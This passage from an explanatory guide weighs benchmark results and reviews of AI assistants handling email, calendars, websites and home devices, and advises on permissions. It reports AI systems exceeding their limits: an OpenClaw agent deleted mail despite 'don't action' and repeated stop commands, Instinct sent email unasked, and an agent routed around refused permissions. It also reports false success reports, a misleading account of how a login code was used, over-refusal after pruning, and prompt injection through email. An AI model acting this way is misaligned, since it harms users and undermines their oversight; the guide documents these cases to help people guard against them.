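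Instructions about the services made an even larger difference. Li and colleagues gave some agents a guide to each service's commands and a page of general rules, such as checking who will receive a file before sharing it. On OpenClaw, the six models completed 39% to 63% of the ordinary tasks with these instructions and 0% to 8% without them. Many agents without the instructions gave up within three steps, and some falsely told the user they had no access to email. With the instructions, the best five models were within 10 points of each other.

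Li and colleagues refined the instructions on the same tasks they used to measure the gain, so it might be smaller on new ones. Still, people choosing an assistant should give at least as much weight to how well it supports their own mail and calendar services as to which model it uses. Most people can't inspect the instructions, but they can try the assistant on a few small jobs in each service.

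### Long histories and conflicting records

An assistant needs only a few calendar entries to find tomorrow's appointment, but it may need months of emails, invoices and bank records to answer "Have I paid everything I owe the builder?" *Claw-Anything* reports that scores fell as the activity history grew longer, as the share of irrelevant events rose, and as more records contradicted each other. Many of its tasks depend on such a contradiction. In some, the calendar and official notices suggest that everything is normal but a chat message reveals a problem, so an agent that checks only the calendar gives a plausible but wrong answer.

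Agents also tend to stop too early in a list. Li and colleagues studied 1,200 trial runs by a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, before their main experiment. The most common failure was to process the first few items and ignore the rest, so they added a rule requiring agents to fetch every page of results and compare the number of items found with the number processed. A user can ask for the same two numbers. A mismatch is easy to spot, though matching numbers don't prove that the agent read everything.

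Notes that an assistant keeps from earlier conversations can cause similar trouble. Liang and colleagues moved the key requirements of four tasks out of the request and into the agent's memory, then added other notes. Qwen3.5-Plus averaged 67 points out of 100 when the memory held only the correct requirements, 44 with irrelevant notes added, 37 with contradictory ones and 34 with misleading ones. On the email-sorting task, misleading or contradictory notes cut the score from 45 to 22.

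Four tasks and one model are weak evidence about assistants in general, but the remedy takes little effort. Anything that must be right, such as a date range, a spending limit or which Dana is meant, belongs in the request, even if the assistant should already have it. Deleting old preferences from the assistant's saved notes also helps. For a search of old mail, naming the sender and the dates gives the assistant less to go through. "List every email from the electricity company since 1 September" is a better request than "Check whether I've missed any bills."

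### Vague requests and unprompted help

When a request is vague, the assistant has to guess what the user would count as success. In Li and colleagues' study, the other task that agents failed in all 33 combinations of model, harness and instructions was "email-ambiguous-cleanup". One task can't establish how agents handle vague requests in general. In another case from the study, an agent running on Opus 4.6 went too far when it was supposed to tidy a mailbox once. It created more than 23 permanent filters that would have kept sorting future mail.

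"Clean up my inbox" leaves open which messages are unwanted, whether to archive or delete them, and whether to do it again tomorrow. A safer request is "Archive newsletters older than 30 days, don't delete anything, and don't create any filters." If the user can't state the rule yet, the assistant can propose a list of messages for her to approve, which is useful in itself and does no harm if the list is bad.

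Unprompted help is even vaguer, because there is no request. Some *Claw-Anything* tasks required the agent to check the user's accounts at intervals and recommend something useful. The success rate was 6.7% on these tasks, compared with 25.9% on tasks with an explicit request. *Claw-Anything* doesn't name the model that produced these figures, and judging whether a suggestion is right is partly subjective.

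Several assistants of late 2026 offer unprompted suggestions, such as the ChatGPT dot that flags a price drop. These can be a useful extra, and the user can ignore poor ones, but it is risky to assume that no suggestion means nothing needs attention. Someone who must not miss a tax deadline should set a calendar alarm for it instead of relying on an assistant to notice it.

### Making the change

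Agents often find the right information and then fail to act on it. This was the most common failure in *Claw-Anything*, while invented facts were comparatively rare. Opus 4.7 was also more prone than another model, Qwen3.6-27B, to ask unnecessary questions or get stuck repeating itself.

Liang and colleagues saw the same weakness in real apps. Their 40 jobs included sorting messages and tracking conference dates, and they added conflicting sources, test entries and inconsistent names to make the jobs harder. After each run, a program checked what had changed in the apps and files. Opus 4.7 had the best average score, 77 out of 100, and scored above 60 on 80% of the jobs. GPT-5.5 averaged 69 and scored above 60 on 65%. These percentages aren't completion rates, because a model can score above 60 without finishing the job. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning where they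 could, which may have lowered the scores.

In 95.4% of the failed runs, a change in an app such as the calendar or mail program was missing, incomplete or in the wrong place. When Liang and colleagues had two models only describe the changes in text, average scores rose by 7 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 5 for Qwen3.5-Plus. So a good description of what should happen to a calendar is not strong evidence that the calendar has changed.

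Websites add their own obstacles. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a different test from *ClawsBench*, gave agents 153 everyday jobs, including purchases, reservations, job applications and account updates, on 144 live websites. The researchers blocked the final request that would have placed each order or sent each form. A language model then compared what the agent had tried to submit with a person's correct version.

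Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of the jobs, more than any of the other seven models. GPT-5.4 completed only 6.5%. All eight models failed the same 68 jobs, and there was no job that all eight completed. Sonnet 4.6 did better on "daily" jobs (44%) than on travel (23%) or work (19%). It completed 50% of the finance jobs, but the published percentages imply that there were only six.

Some agents ran into the websites' defenses against bots, and others refused harmless requests. Many filled in most of a form and stopped before pressing the last button. Zhang and colleagues count this as a failure, which is correct for an agent working alone. But a user who is present may want the assistant to stop there so she can check the details and press "Buy" herself. The low scores are therefore a stronger argument against unattended purchases than against letting an assistant fill in a form.

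An assistant that spends unusually long on a website may be failing at the task. Sonnet 4.6 typically made 64 browser tool calls when it succeeded and 120 when it failed, often because it kept retrying a blocked page. If a booking is taking much longer than similar ones did, it may be better to stop the assistant and look at the page.

### What users report

People who use these assistants every day are often more positive about them than you would expect from the test scores. In *Why Can't AI Empty My Inbox?*, Cal Newport describes letting an assistant called Cora filter one of his inboxes. It left him with far fewer messages, almost all of which interested him. Siegler relies on his agents to sort his mail, but not to answer it.

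An assistant can make mistakes in sorting email without doing much harm. Cora sometimes filtered out messages it should have left, but Newport could find them in its daily briefings, and nothing urgent came to that inbox. The two accounts support handing over the sorting of mail, though neither writer counted the errors. They don't help much in judging whether an assistant can rearrange a week of meetings.

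The contrast also reflects how researchers choose tasks. They want a test that separates good models from better ones, so they leave out jobs that every model can do and add conflicts and clutter. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALCLAWBENCH*, instead rebuilt 281 jobs from real OpenClaw sessions, keeping roughly the same mix of requests. The best of 14 models completed 65.8%, nearly twice GPT-5.5's score in *Claw-Anything*. Most of these jobs were developers' work with files and commands, so the result is only indirect evidence about email. It suggests that ordinary requests are easier than the hardest tests imply, though success is still far from certain.

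The models in the email, calendar and website tests are also older than the best ones available in December 2026. *Claw-Anything* and Liang and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, while the tests by Li and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and the Claude 4.6 models. Reliability can improve quickly between versions. Claude Fable rose from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2 on Kelly and colleagues' strictest measure.

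Training on similar jobs can also help. In *Claw-Anything*, training a small open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on 1,500 successful runs from other simulated lives raised its single-try success rate from 9.8% to 33.5%, almost level with GPT-5.5. Current assistants may therefore do considerably better than the percentages here. The order of difficulty is more likely to stay the same, because long histories and extra services give any agent more chances to go wrong.

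### Deciding what to hand over

A job doesn't need a perfect success rate to be worth handing over. Suppose it takes T minutes by hand, asking the assistant and checking the result takes C minutes, and putting a failure right takes R minutes. With a success rate of s, handing it over saves time on average if:

C + (1 − s) × R < T

Consider a job that takes ten minutes by hand. If asking the assistant and checking its work takes three minutes, and repairing a failure takes another fifteen, handing over the job saves time on average only when the assistant succeeds more than 53% of the time. The user spends an average of six minutes at an 80% success rate and almost thirteen at 35%. This calculation leaves out errors that the check misses and damage that nobody can undo, so a payment or a message to an employer needs a much higher success rate than a draft.

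The recommendations below combine the test results with how easily a user could notice and reverse a mistake.

| Job | Evidence | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting or summarizing new mail without deleting any | Favorable accounts from Newport and Siegler, though neither counted errors | Hand it over, and look through the filtered mail regularly |
| Finding a fact or drafting a reply within one service | Agents did 23 points better on single-service tasks (Li and colleagues) | Hand it over, and read the draft before it goes out |
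| Making one clearly described change to a calendar or reminder list | Nearly all failed runs had a missing or wrong change in an app (Liang and colleagues) | Hand it over with exact details, then open the app and look |
| A job across several services | GPT-5.5 completed 34.5% of tasks that averaged ten services (*Claw-Anything*) | Split it into parts and check each one |
| Searching months of records | Scores fell with longer histories and conflicting records (*Claw-Anything*) | Name the senders and dates, and don't treat the result as complete |
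| A vague cleanup | No agent completed the one ambiguous email task (Li and colleagues) | State the rule, or ask for a list to approve first |
| A purchase, booking or account form on a website | The best model completed 33.3% (Zhang and colleagues) | Let it fill in the form, and press the final button yourself |
| Noticing what needs attention without being asked | 6.7% success, against 25.9% with a request (*Claw-Anything*) | Welcome the suggestions, but set your own alarms for deadlines |
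| The same job every day, unattended | Getting every try right is harder than getting one right, even on easy questions (Kelly and colleagues) | Watch several runs first, and choose jobs where a mistake is easy to undo |

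## Choosing music and home-device jobs to hand over

Home commands are usually shorter than email and calendar jobs, and the user is often close enough to see or hear the result. In simulated homes, the best models carried out more than nine in ten commands for a single device, but they got about a third of automatic routines wrong. Real products also have problems with accounts and settings. Reviewers of Alexa+ found it sometimes announced music that wasn't playing.

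### Why a newer assistant can fail at an old command

Older voice assistants matched each request to a fixed command. "Play Billy Joel" fitted the pattern of "play" followed by a name, so the software only had to recognize the name and pass it to the default music service. Users had to learn phrases that fitted, such as "turn on the kitchen sink light", an example from Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon's Assistant Desperately Needed* (2025). When a request fitted no pattern, the user usually heard an apology, which was annoying but made it clear that nothing had happened.

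Alexa+ also understands "turn on the light over the sink". When the reviewer remarked that the bathroom was damp, it switched on the exhaust fan. It can do this because a language model writes the tool call instead of picking a command from a list. But the model may then have to choose details that the older software took from a setting. "Play jazz in the kitchen" involves at least four choices:

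| Choice | What the user means | A plausible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Start playing now | Search for jazz and show the results |
| Device | The kitchen speaker | The kitchen display, which has its volume at zero |
| Service | The Spotify account the user pays for | A service the user has never set up |
| Music | Any jazz | A song with "jazz" in its title |

Mistakes like the one in the last row do happen. Someone testing Siri AI before its release wanted songs from a playlist of favorites and got "All My Favorite Songs" by Weezer.

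The older systems also had many faults. Del Rey (2025), in *Is a 'pretty good' Alexa+ good enough to pull off a comeback*, recalls that the original Alexa had more and more trouble with basic requests. The Consumer Reports reviewer had started moving his home to another system before Alexa+ changed his mind. People who used only a few commands and knew the exact words have the most to lose from the change.

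### Scores in simulated homes

*HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, May 2025) tested 13 models on commands for 100 simulated homes, each with at least 47 devices. Many of the commands were impossible because the device didn't exist or lacked the requested function. A model passed only if it got every part of a command right.

| Command | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with four worked examples | o3-mini with four worked examples |
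|---|---|---|---|
| One device, possible | 47% | 74% | 84% |
| One device, impossible | 79% | 87% | 88% |
| Several devices, all possible | 14% | 46% | 58% |
| Several devices, all impossible | 0% | 62% | 64% |
| Several devices, some impossible | 2% | 23% | 38% |

These models are now old, and some of their errors would matter little in a real home. About a third of GPT-4o's errors involved the format of the answer, such as unwanted quotation marks around a setting. Others would have been real failures. When asked to lower a speaker's volume by 3 from 28, GPT-4o set it to 20. It also refused to set a bedroom light to 50% because the light was off.

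*SMH-Bench* (2026), published in June by the appliance maker Midea and several universities, has 1,100 tasks and covers more of what people ask for. Its simulator tracks the state of every device, such as a lamp's brightness or an air conditioner's target temperature. A control command passed only if the right devices ended up in the right state and nothing else changed. GPT-5 graded answers and clarifying questions, and it agreed with human experts on 98% of a sample of 200.

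The table shows four of the 13 models, each given tools for looking up and controlling devices. Qwen3.5-4B, an open model, was the smallest in the test.

| Task | Example | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control one device | Set the water heater to 45 degrees | 94% | 93% | 94% | 69% |
| Control several devices | Dim all lights that are above 80% to 40% | 84% | 81% | 78% | 46% |
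| Handle an unclear request | "The room is too dark" | 92% | 91% | 85% | 72% |
| Set up an automatic routine | Turn off the foyer light after 15 minutes without movement in the kitchen | 64% | 69% | 49% | 21% |
| Follow up on an earlier request | "Turn on the speaker too" | 89% | 85% | 87% | 65% |
| Use a remembered preference | "Time to sleep" | 86% | 80% | 74% | 57% |
| Answer a question about the home | How many fans are on? | 88% | 92% | 91% | 76% |

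Agents handled unclear home requests surprisingly well, given how badly they handled the vague email cleanup. A request about a home has fewer possible meanings than one about an inbox, and a sensible clarifying question could count as a correct response. In a second setup, where the model got a full description of the home but had to answer in a single reply without tools, Sonnet 4.6's score on unclear requests fell from 91% to 61%. The models also differed in which mistake they made more often in this setup. GPT-5.4 asked a question 60 times when it should have acted, and acted 25 times when it should have asked. For Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 14 and 46, so it was more likely to change something on a guess.

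The size of the home had little effect on commands for one device. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 96% of them in small homes, averaging about six devices, and 93% in a house with 135. On commands for several devices, its completion rate fell from 95% to 74%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 81% to 14%. The large-house figures are rough because they come from a single layout with 30 one-device tasks and 50 multi-device tasks. But they suggest that as a household adds devices, an assistant should still be able to handle "turn off the hall lamp" but may fail at "turn off every light except the ones in occupied rooms".

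Automatic routines were the hardest task for nearly every model. The assistant has to specify a trigger and an action, and either can be wrong. In one case, an agent had to set the stair and corridor lights to turn on at half brightness whenever sensors detected a person. It looked through the sensors and asked the user a question about them, but never created the routine. With tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro left out the trigger 13 times and wrote one that failed the check another 18 times. For GPT-5.4, the counts were 44 and 18. A user may not notice a missing or faulty routine until it should have run.

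Even a command to a single device can fail if the agent leaves out a setting. One agent that had to start a water heater found the right heater and looked up which settings the command required: a mode, a quantity of water and a temperature. It then sent only the mode, and the simulator rejected the call.

The setup without tools in *SMH-Bench* shows one way a false report of success can arise. The model had to write its commands and its confirmation to the user in the same reply, before any device had responded. A message such as "Done. I raised the bedroom air conditioner's temperature" would therefore be false if the simulator rejected the command. *SMH-Bench* didn't measure how often the models falsely reported success. A product can avoid this kind of error by waiting for the device's response before writing the confirmation.

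### What a smaller model gets wrong first

Stronger models have appeared since these tests, but a home assistant may not use one. Lamp commands are short and frequent, and people expect a quick response, so developers have reason to use a smaller model or switch off reasoning. When *SMH-Bench* switched off DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning, the model's overall score fell by 7 points with tools and 18 points without them.

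Developers can also shrink a model by removing parts of it, which is called pruning. Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026), at Amazon's Alexa Home AI group, studied the effects of pruning in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* They pruned four open Qwen models, trained them on home commands, and tested them on more than 19,500 requests. They split each command into four parts. In "dim the bedroom light to 50", the operation is "set", the device is the bedroom light, the argument is brightness, and the value is 50.

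Removing half of a conventional model lowered its accuracy by an average of 24.2 points for the device, 21.1 for the operation, 20.7 for the value and 14.5 for the argument. A weakened model is therefore more likely to recognize that the user wants a light dimmed than to choose the right light and the right level. Home commands repeat the same few operations, but the right device and value depend on the home and the request.

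Heavy pruning also made some models refuse to act. The original Qwen3-4B refused 7.7% of possible commands, and a version with half of it removed refused 80.8%. That version also refused 99.9% of impossible commands, so it would have looked almost perfect on a test with only those.

Pruning a tenth of a conventional model reduced its accuracy by less than 0.6% in seven of eight cases. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some of its specialized parts for each token, lost almost no accuracy when the researchers removed 70% of those parts. But 14.1% of its results on the *HomeBench* commands switched between right and wrong at some point as they removed more of the model. A command that worked last month could therefore fail after an update even if the assistant's average accuracy stays the same.

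Chance also affects whether a request succeeds. Zhang, Lange and colleagues ran the unpruned version of that model three times on the same requests, with some randomness in its choice of words. On Amazon's own data, it was right in some runs and wrong in others for 6.3% of the simplest requests and 12.8% of those that involved several actions or needed clarification. So one success doesn't show that a command will work every evening, which is the kind of reliability pass^k measures. The researchers don't say which models run Alexa+ or whether Amazon has pruned them.

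### What reviewers found

Simulated homes don't have mislabeled speakers or music accounts that stop working. Pogue (2026) tested the real product for *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, using a new Echo Show that Amazon had lent him. Alexa+ got about half of his 135 tasks right.

He asked for "Take Five" by Dave Brubeck and heard "'Round Midnight" by the Wes Montgomery Trio. When he objected, Alexa+ announced that "Take Five" was playing but put on a Gerry Mulligan piece. After a second objection, it announced the Dave Brubeck Quartet's version, but 23 seconds of silence followed. He asked whether it had crashed, and it replied that the song should be playing. It offered to check the playback only after he said he couldn't hear anything, and then it reported that this hadn't worked.

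After hours of troubleshooting, Pogue found that Alexa+ was treating his Spotify account as a free one, which doesn't allow requests for individual songs. None of the messages had mentioned the account. After he removed it and added it again, he could ask for particular songs and bands.

A request for a playlist of Broadway opening numbers went wrong in a similar way. Alexa+ announced a Spotify mix and played songs from *Sweeney Todd* and *Les Misérables*. When the user complained, it claimed to have created a new playlist of real opening numbers, then played the finale of *Company*. Alexa+ could create playlists only on Amazon Music. Like an assistant that has no way to text Dana, it gave a false confirmation because it lacked the tool for the job.

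Repeating the request didn't help in either case, because the fault was outside the conversation. Asking the assistant for directions may also fail. When Pogue asked how to see his past commands, Alexa+ described buttons that didn't exist. The history was under "Chats" in the app's menu.

A year earlier, in July 2025, Alexa+ also told Del Rey that Spotify was playing when it was playing on neither the device in front of him nor an old Echo downstairs. Naming the device in the request fixed the problem. An Amazon spokesperson suggested changing the default device for Spotify in the Alexa app, but Del Rey gave up after trying for about ten minutes.

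Pogue also had trouble with home devices. Alexa+ could read the temperature from his thermostats but couldn't change it, though it did report that something had gone wrong. The app listed a Sonos speaker as a smart light, so a lighting command could go to the wrong device. When he asked to see his front-door camera, Alexa+ announced the view but showed a blank screen.

Other commands worked well, including ordering an Uber by voice. He called the calendar features "rock-solid", including requests such as "Move my board meeting from Tuesday to Friday at 3 p.m." Amazon replied that his account didn't reflect most customers' experience and that feedback was increasingly positive. The company had begun fixing several of the bugs and was investigating others.

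Consumer Reports' reviewer had a much better experience with the same assistant. He could control the lights, thermostat and blinds with one sentence, and Alexa+ created a working routine from a spoken description. He was much harsher about the Alexa app, whose home controls he found buggy. Alexa+ also failed for weeks to recognize a motorized kitchen curtain he had already added to the app, then suddenly began to operate it.

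Siri AI has had better reviews. Pogue tested it with 125 requests in September 2026, and Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026) quotes him calling it "a life changer". The article mentions "a few failures" and takes them as a sign that Apple needs to connect Siri to more apps, including Health. Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, also describes Pogue as impressed. Before the release, *The New Siri AI* reported bugs and quirks but judged Siri AI far better than the old Siri.

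Pogue's praise for Siri makes it harder to dismiss his Alexa+ review as dislike of AI assistants. But "about half" is a poor estimate of how often Alexa+ fails at ordinary commands. Many of his tasks came from Amazon's list of things to try, which includes podcasts and personalized songs, and a single account fault could spoil every request for a particular song. Online complaints are even harder to turn into a rate, since people rarely post about commands that work. The reviews are more useful as examples of what a failure looks like, while *SMH-Bench* is better evidence of which kinds of command are difficult.

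### Lamps and music

A command for one named lamp is among the safest jobs to hand over. Models usually get it right, and a person in the room can see at once if they don't. A command for several rooms requires checking each room, because a person on the sofa can't see whether a lamp upstairs was missed.

With music, what the user hears is better evidence of what the assistant did than its announcement. Naming the device and the service, as in "Play 'Take Five' by Dave Brubeck on Spotify on the kitchen speaker", leaves the model fewer choices. For a new playlist, the user should look at the track list, because the rest may not fit even if one song does. If the wrong song plays twice, the user should then check the linked account and the default speaker in the app.

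### Locks, heating and alarms

The same error rate matters much more for a door lock than for a lamp. In *SMH-Bench*, the best score for one-device commands when models worked with tools was 94%. If an assistant carried out lock commands at that rate, someone who locks up by voice every night would have about 22 failures a year. A particular lock could fail much less often, but an unlocked door looks the same as a locked one from across the room, so a spoken "Done" isn't enough to confirm that it's locked.

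| Command | What could go wrong unnoticed | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the front door | The assistant locks another door, or the bolt jams | Try the handle |
| Unlock the door for a visitor | The wrong door opens, or the right one stays unlocked afterwards | Look at every door with a smart lock |
| Set the heating to 19°C | The room changes too slowly to show a mistake | Read the target temperature and mode on the thermostat |
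| Turn on the security alarm | The system stays off, or covers only part of the house | Look at the alarm's own panel |
| Set an alarm for 6 am | The alarm has the wrong day, or is set for 6 pm | Look at the list of alarms, and set a second one for a flight |
| Describe what a camera recorded | The description leaves out an event or invents one | Open the recording |

Camera questions belong in this group because people may use the answers to decide whether their home is safe. When Pogue asked about recent deliveries, Alexa+ mentioned one from 6 July but missed a huge box that had arrived the day before. Misread images also caused most of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test of newer models, so a better model may still describe a recording incorrectly.

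Routines for locks and heating need the most careful check, because models often set them up incorrectly and they run when nobody is watching. The user should open the new routine in the app and read its trigger, hours and devices. Consumer Reports' reviewer asked Alexa+ to turn on backyard lights when a camera detected motion "in the middle of the night", and it set the hours to 10 pm to 6 am. That suited him, but someone else might have meant midnight to 4 am. After reading the routine, the user should trigger it once and watch what happens.

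A routine that passes this check can be more dependable than a spoken command, because the language model doesn't have to interpret the request every night. The routine can still fail if the lock loses its connection or runs out of battery, so it's worth trying the handle before bed.

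## Setting permissions and approvals before the assistant acts

Giving an assistant suitable jobs makes mistakes less frequent, but its permissions determine how much damage a mistake can do. In two incidents in 2026, assistants did more with people's email than their users had agreed to.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave OpenClaw access to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." It started deleting mail anyway. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot of the chat in which one command was meant to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Yue wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the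 Mac mini that hosted it and shut down its processes.

Yue blamed compaction, which shortens the record of a long run. The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction. She wasn't sure this explained everything. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

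Accounts of the incident differ on how much the agent deleted. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, wrote that it deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central and OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) put the loss at hundreds of emails. PC Gamer quotes a reply on X claiming that OpenClaw aborts its work if the user just says "stop", but none of the messages in the screenshot consisted of that word alone.

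The agent later wrote that it had violated her instruction. That doesn't prove the instruction was still in its input while it was deleting mail, because it wrote this in response to her complaint. It also wrote that it had saved a hard rule in its memory to get approval first. But that rule is just more text in the model's input, and a later run could lose or ignore it in the same way.

### Instinct

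In August 2026, two early users reported problems with Instinct, an assistant that Spear Street Technology was testing privately. One of them, Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, said the assistant had sent a harmless email from her account without checking with her, and she disconnected her email. Spear Street later said it had made changes to prevent some actions, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026).

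The other user, Claire Vo, disconnected Instinct from her Google account, and three hours later it summarized some of her emails. OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*, an AI-generated summary, says that Instinct "continued accessing inboxes after access was revoked". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* (2026) says more narrowly that Instinct had kept copies of emails it had read earlier, the newest dating from before the disconnection, and that nobody confirmed it still had access to the mailbox. Disconnecting an account should stop an assistant from reading new mail, but the user may have to ask the company separately to delete its copies.

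### Five levels of permission

Most assistants offer some of the settings below, and many let the user choose a different one for each service. The second column shows how each setting applies to the request about the dentist, Dana and the jazz, in which four tool calls made changes.

| Setting | The dentist request | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | The assistant finds the appointment and the free times, and the user does the rest | It can't send, delete or buy anything | It saves the least work |
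| Drafts only | It also writes the text to Dana but leaves it unsent | The user sees the exact words first | The user has to finish the job, and a booking or a lamp has no draft |
| Approval for each action | It asks up to four times | The user can stop a wrong action | The user has to be available, and may approve without reading |
| Limits on spending and recipients | It texts Dana, who is on the approved list, but asks before paying a fee | It interrupts the user only for unusual actions | A mistake within the limits goes through |
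| Free action | It does everything and then reports | It can work while the user is busy or asleep | The user learns of a mistake afterwards, if at all |

Read-only access also makes one kind of false report easy to recognize. If an assistant that can only read mail says it has archived 40 newsletters, the user knows it hasn't. But read access is still risky, because mailboxes receive login codes. Wajo, a company that sells a rival assistant, collected complaints about other products in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026). In one complaint, a user asked Instinct to cancel two event RSVPs. It took a login code from his Gmail to get into the site, then told him it had used a saved session.

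Hostinger's *How to build an AI email assistant with OpenClaw* recommends starting with the minimum permissions and limiting the first version of the assistant to writing drafts. This suits email well because reading a draft usually takes less time than writing one.

Limits need precise wording. "Don't spend more than $100" could mean $100 per purchase or in total, with or without delivery. The safest reading is that the limit covers the total charged for the whole job, including fees. A limit on recipients should also cover people copied on a message, because "reply all" can reach someone the user didn't have in mind.

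Since August 2026, Claude has been able to send, reply to and forward Gmail messages without asking for approval, if the user enables this, according to OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026). Before letting an assistant do this, a user should find out how to stop it and try the stop command during a harmless job. Knowing where to disconnect the assistant in the mail provider's own settings also helps, in case the stop command fails.

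### What the user can undo

The right setting depends heavily on whether the user can reverse the action.

| How easy it is to undo | Examples | Suggested setting |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Labeling an email, saving a draft, adding a private calendar entry, turning on a lamp | Free action |
| Possible for a while, or only in part | Moving mail to the trash, ordering something returnable, moving an event with guests | Limits, with approval for anything outside them |
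| Hard or impossible | Sending an email, revealing a home address, paying a stranger, buying a nonrefundable ticket | A draft, or approval for each action |

The number of items also affects how easily an action can be undone. A user can easily return one archived email to the inbox, but after an assistant has archived 3,000, she may not know which ones belonged there. A limit of, say, 20 emails per run would keep a cleanup easy to undo.

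Coding agents are a poor guide to how much freedom to give an assistant that handles email or payments. A programmer can have an agent work on a copy of a program, then test the copy and compare it with the original before anyone uses it. Version-control software keeps earlier versions, so the programmer can restore one if a fault appears later. These safeguards fail if the agent works directly on a live system, but they're available for most everyday programming.

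Email has only the first of these safeguards, the draft. The assistant can't test how a landlord will react to a message, and the user can't take it back once he has read it. The user can send a correction, but the landlord will still have the original. A payment is similar, because a refund is a new transaction that usually depends on the shop or the bank. Some shops don't even show a final review page, so the assistant has to ask before it clicks "Buy Now".

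Approval requests often don't show whether an action is reversible. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, suggests that makers include this information in the request and add a stronger warning or a second confirmation when an action would be hard to undo.

### Why a software limit is stronger than an instruction

An instruction such as "ask before you send anything" is part of the model's input. It makes a request for approval more likely, but it doesn't prevent the model from writing a tool call that sends an email. The harness can drop the instruction during a long run, as apparently happened to Yue. The model can also fail to recognize that the instruction applies, even when it is still in the input.

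A software limit acts on the tool call instead. Suppose the assistant writes `send_email(to="office@movers.example")`. A guardrail compares the address with the approved list, finds no match, and holds the message until the user decides whether to send it. This check works the same way even if the model has lost the user's instructions. With a read-only connection, the mail service rejects any request to delete. If Yue had connected her inbox that way, OpenClaw could not have deleted any emails, even if it lost her instruction.

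The limit is stronger still if the assistant can't change it. OpenClaw has full access to its computer, so a limit in a settings file there is weaker than one the mail provider enforces. A prepaid card with $50 on it limits the loss from purchases to $50.

Users can't always tell whether an assistant lacks permission to act or has only been told not to. Hostinger's tutorial suggests testing this by asking for a draft reply and adding "but do not send it". If a draft appears, the assistant followed the instruction that time, but it may still have been able to send the message. The permissions listed on the account's connection page are better evidence of what the assistant can do.

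Software limits also have gaps. A check on recipients won't catch the wrong day in the text to Dana. A check on single actions can miss their combined effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action permitted by itself can complete something the user forbade. For example, a user may forbid sharing a contract outside the company but allow the assistant to file documents and invite people to folders. If the assistant puts the contract in a folder and then invites an outside supplier to that folder, it has shared the contract through two permitted actions.

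Refusing a permission request may rule out only one way of reaching a result. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, and the agent carried on with another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. A user who doesn't want the result at all should therefore say so when she refuses.

Some systems try to turn a rule written in ordinary language into a software limit. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes one called Conleash. A user can write "never send the w2 file to others" (a W-2 is a US tax form), and Conleash enforces the rule while the agent works. The rule no longer depends on the agent remembering it, but Conleash still has to interpret it correctly.

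Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* that instructions hidden in an email or a web page can also steer an assistant. This is another reason not to rely on instructions alone to control it.

### Wajo's test of trust and completion

In September 2026, Wajo published a test of how much such checks help. Wajo designed the tasks and sells Fo, the assistant that ranked first. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) describe the test in a paper with the same title as the company's post.

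The researchers built a simulated world of restaurants, shops, clinics and other businesses, each with its own website, inbox and phone line, and added people who answered email, such as a landlord and a building manager. The assistant worked for a simulated user who had a fixed intention and answered questions according to it, but never volunteered the answers.

The test measured completion on 104 errands with built-in difficulties, such as a declined card or a discount code that appeared only on the cart page. Another 60 tasks contained traps. In one kind, the user says something like "see what Dana thinks" about a draft he hasn't approved. The assistant should ask before sending it, and if it asks, the user says no. Every trap had a matched control that differed in one detail, so an assistant couldn't do well by refusing everything. In the control for this example, the user says yes and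 the assistant must send the draft.

Other traps tempted the assistant to agree to something on the user's behalf, to reveal a private detail on a shared email thread, or to make a claim without a source. Each task ran three times. Programs then checked the businesses' records and the mailboxes, and language models judged what the programs couldn't settle. The trust rate is the share of runs with traps in which the assistant did none of the things the traps were designed to catch.

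Wajo ran Fo with and without its guardrails and compared it with three base models that had the same tools but only a one-sentence instruction to act for the user. OpenClaw ran as installed, with its own tools.

| System | Errands completed | Errands completed in all three tries | Trust rate on traps | Controls passed | User replies per trap run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fo | 71% | 62% | 94% | 91% | 0.82 |
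| Fo without guardrails | 70% | 63% | 88% | 93% | 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 57% | 75% | 94% | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 40% | 72% | 94% | 0.23 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 50% | 38% | 59% | 95% | 0.50 |
| OpenClaw | 42% | 22% | 74% | 92% | Not recorded |

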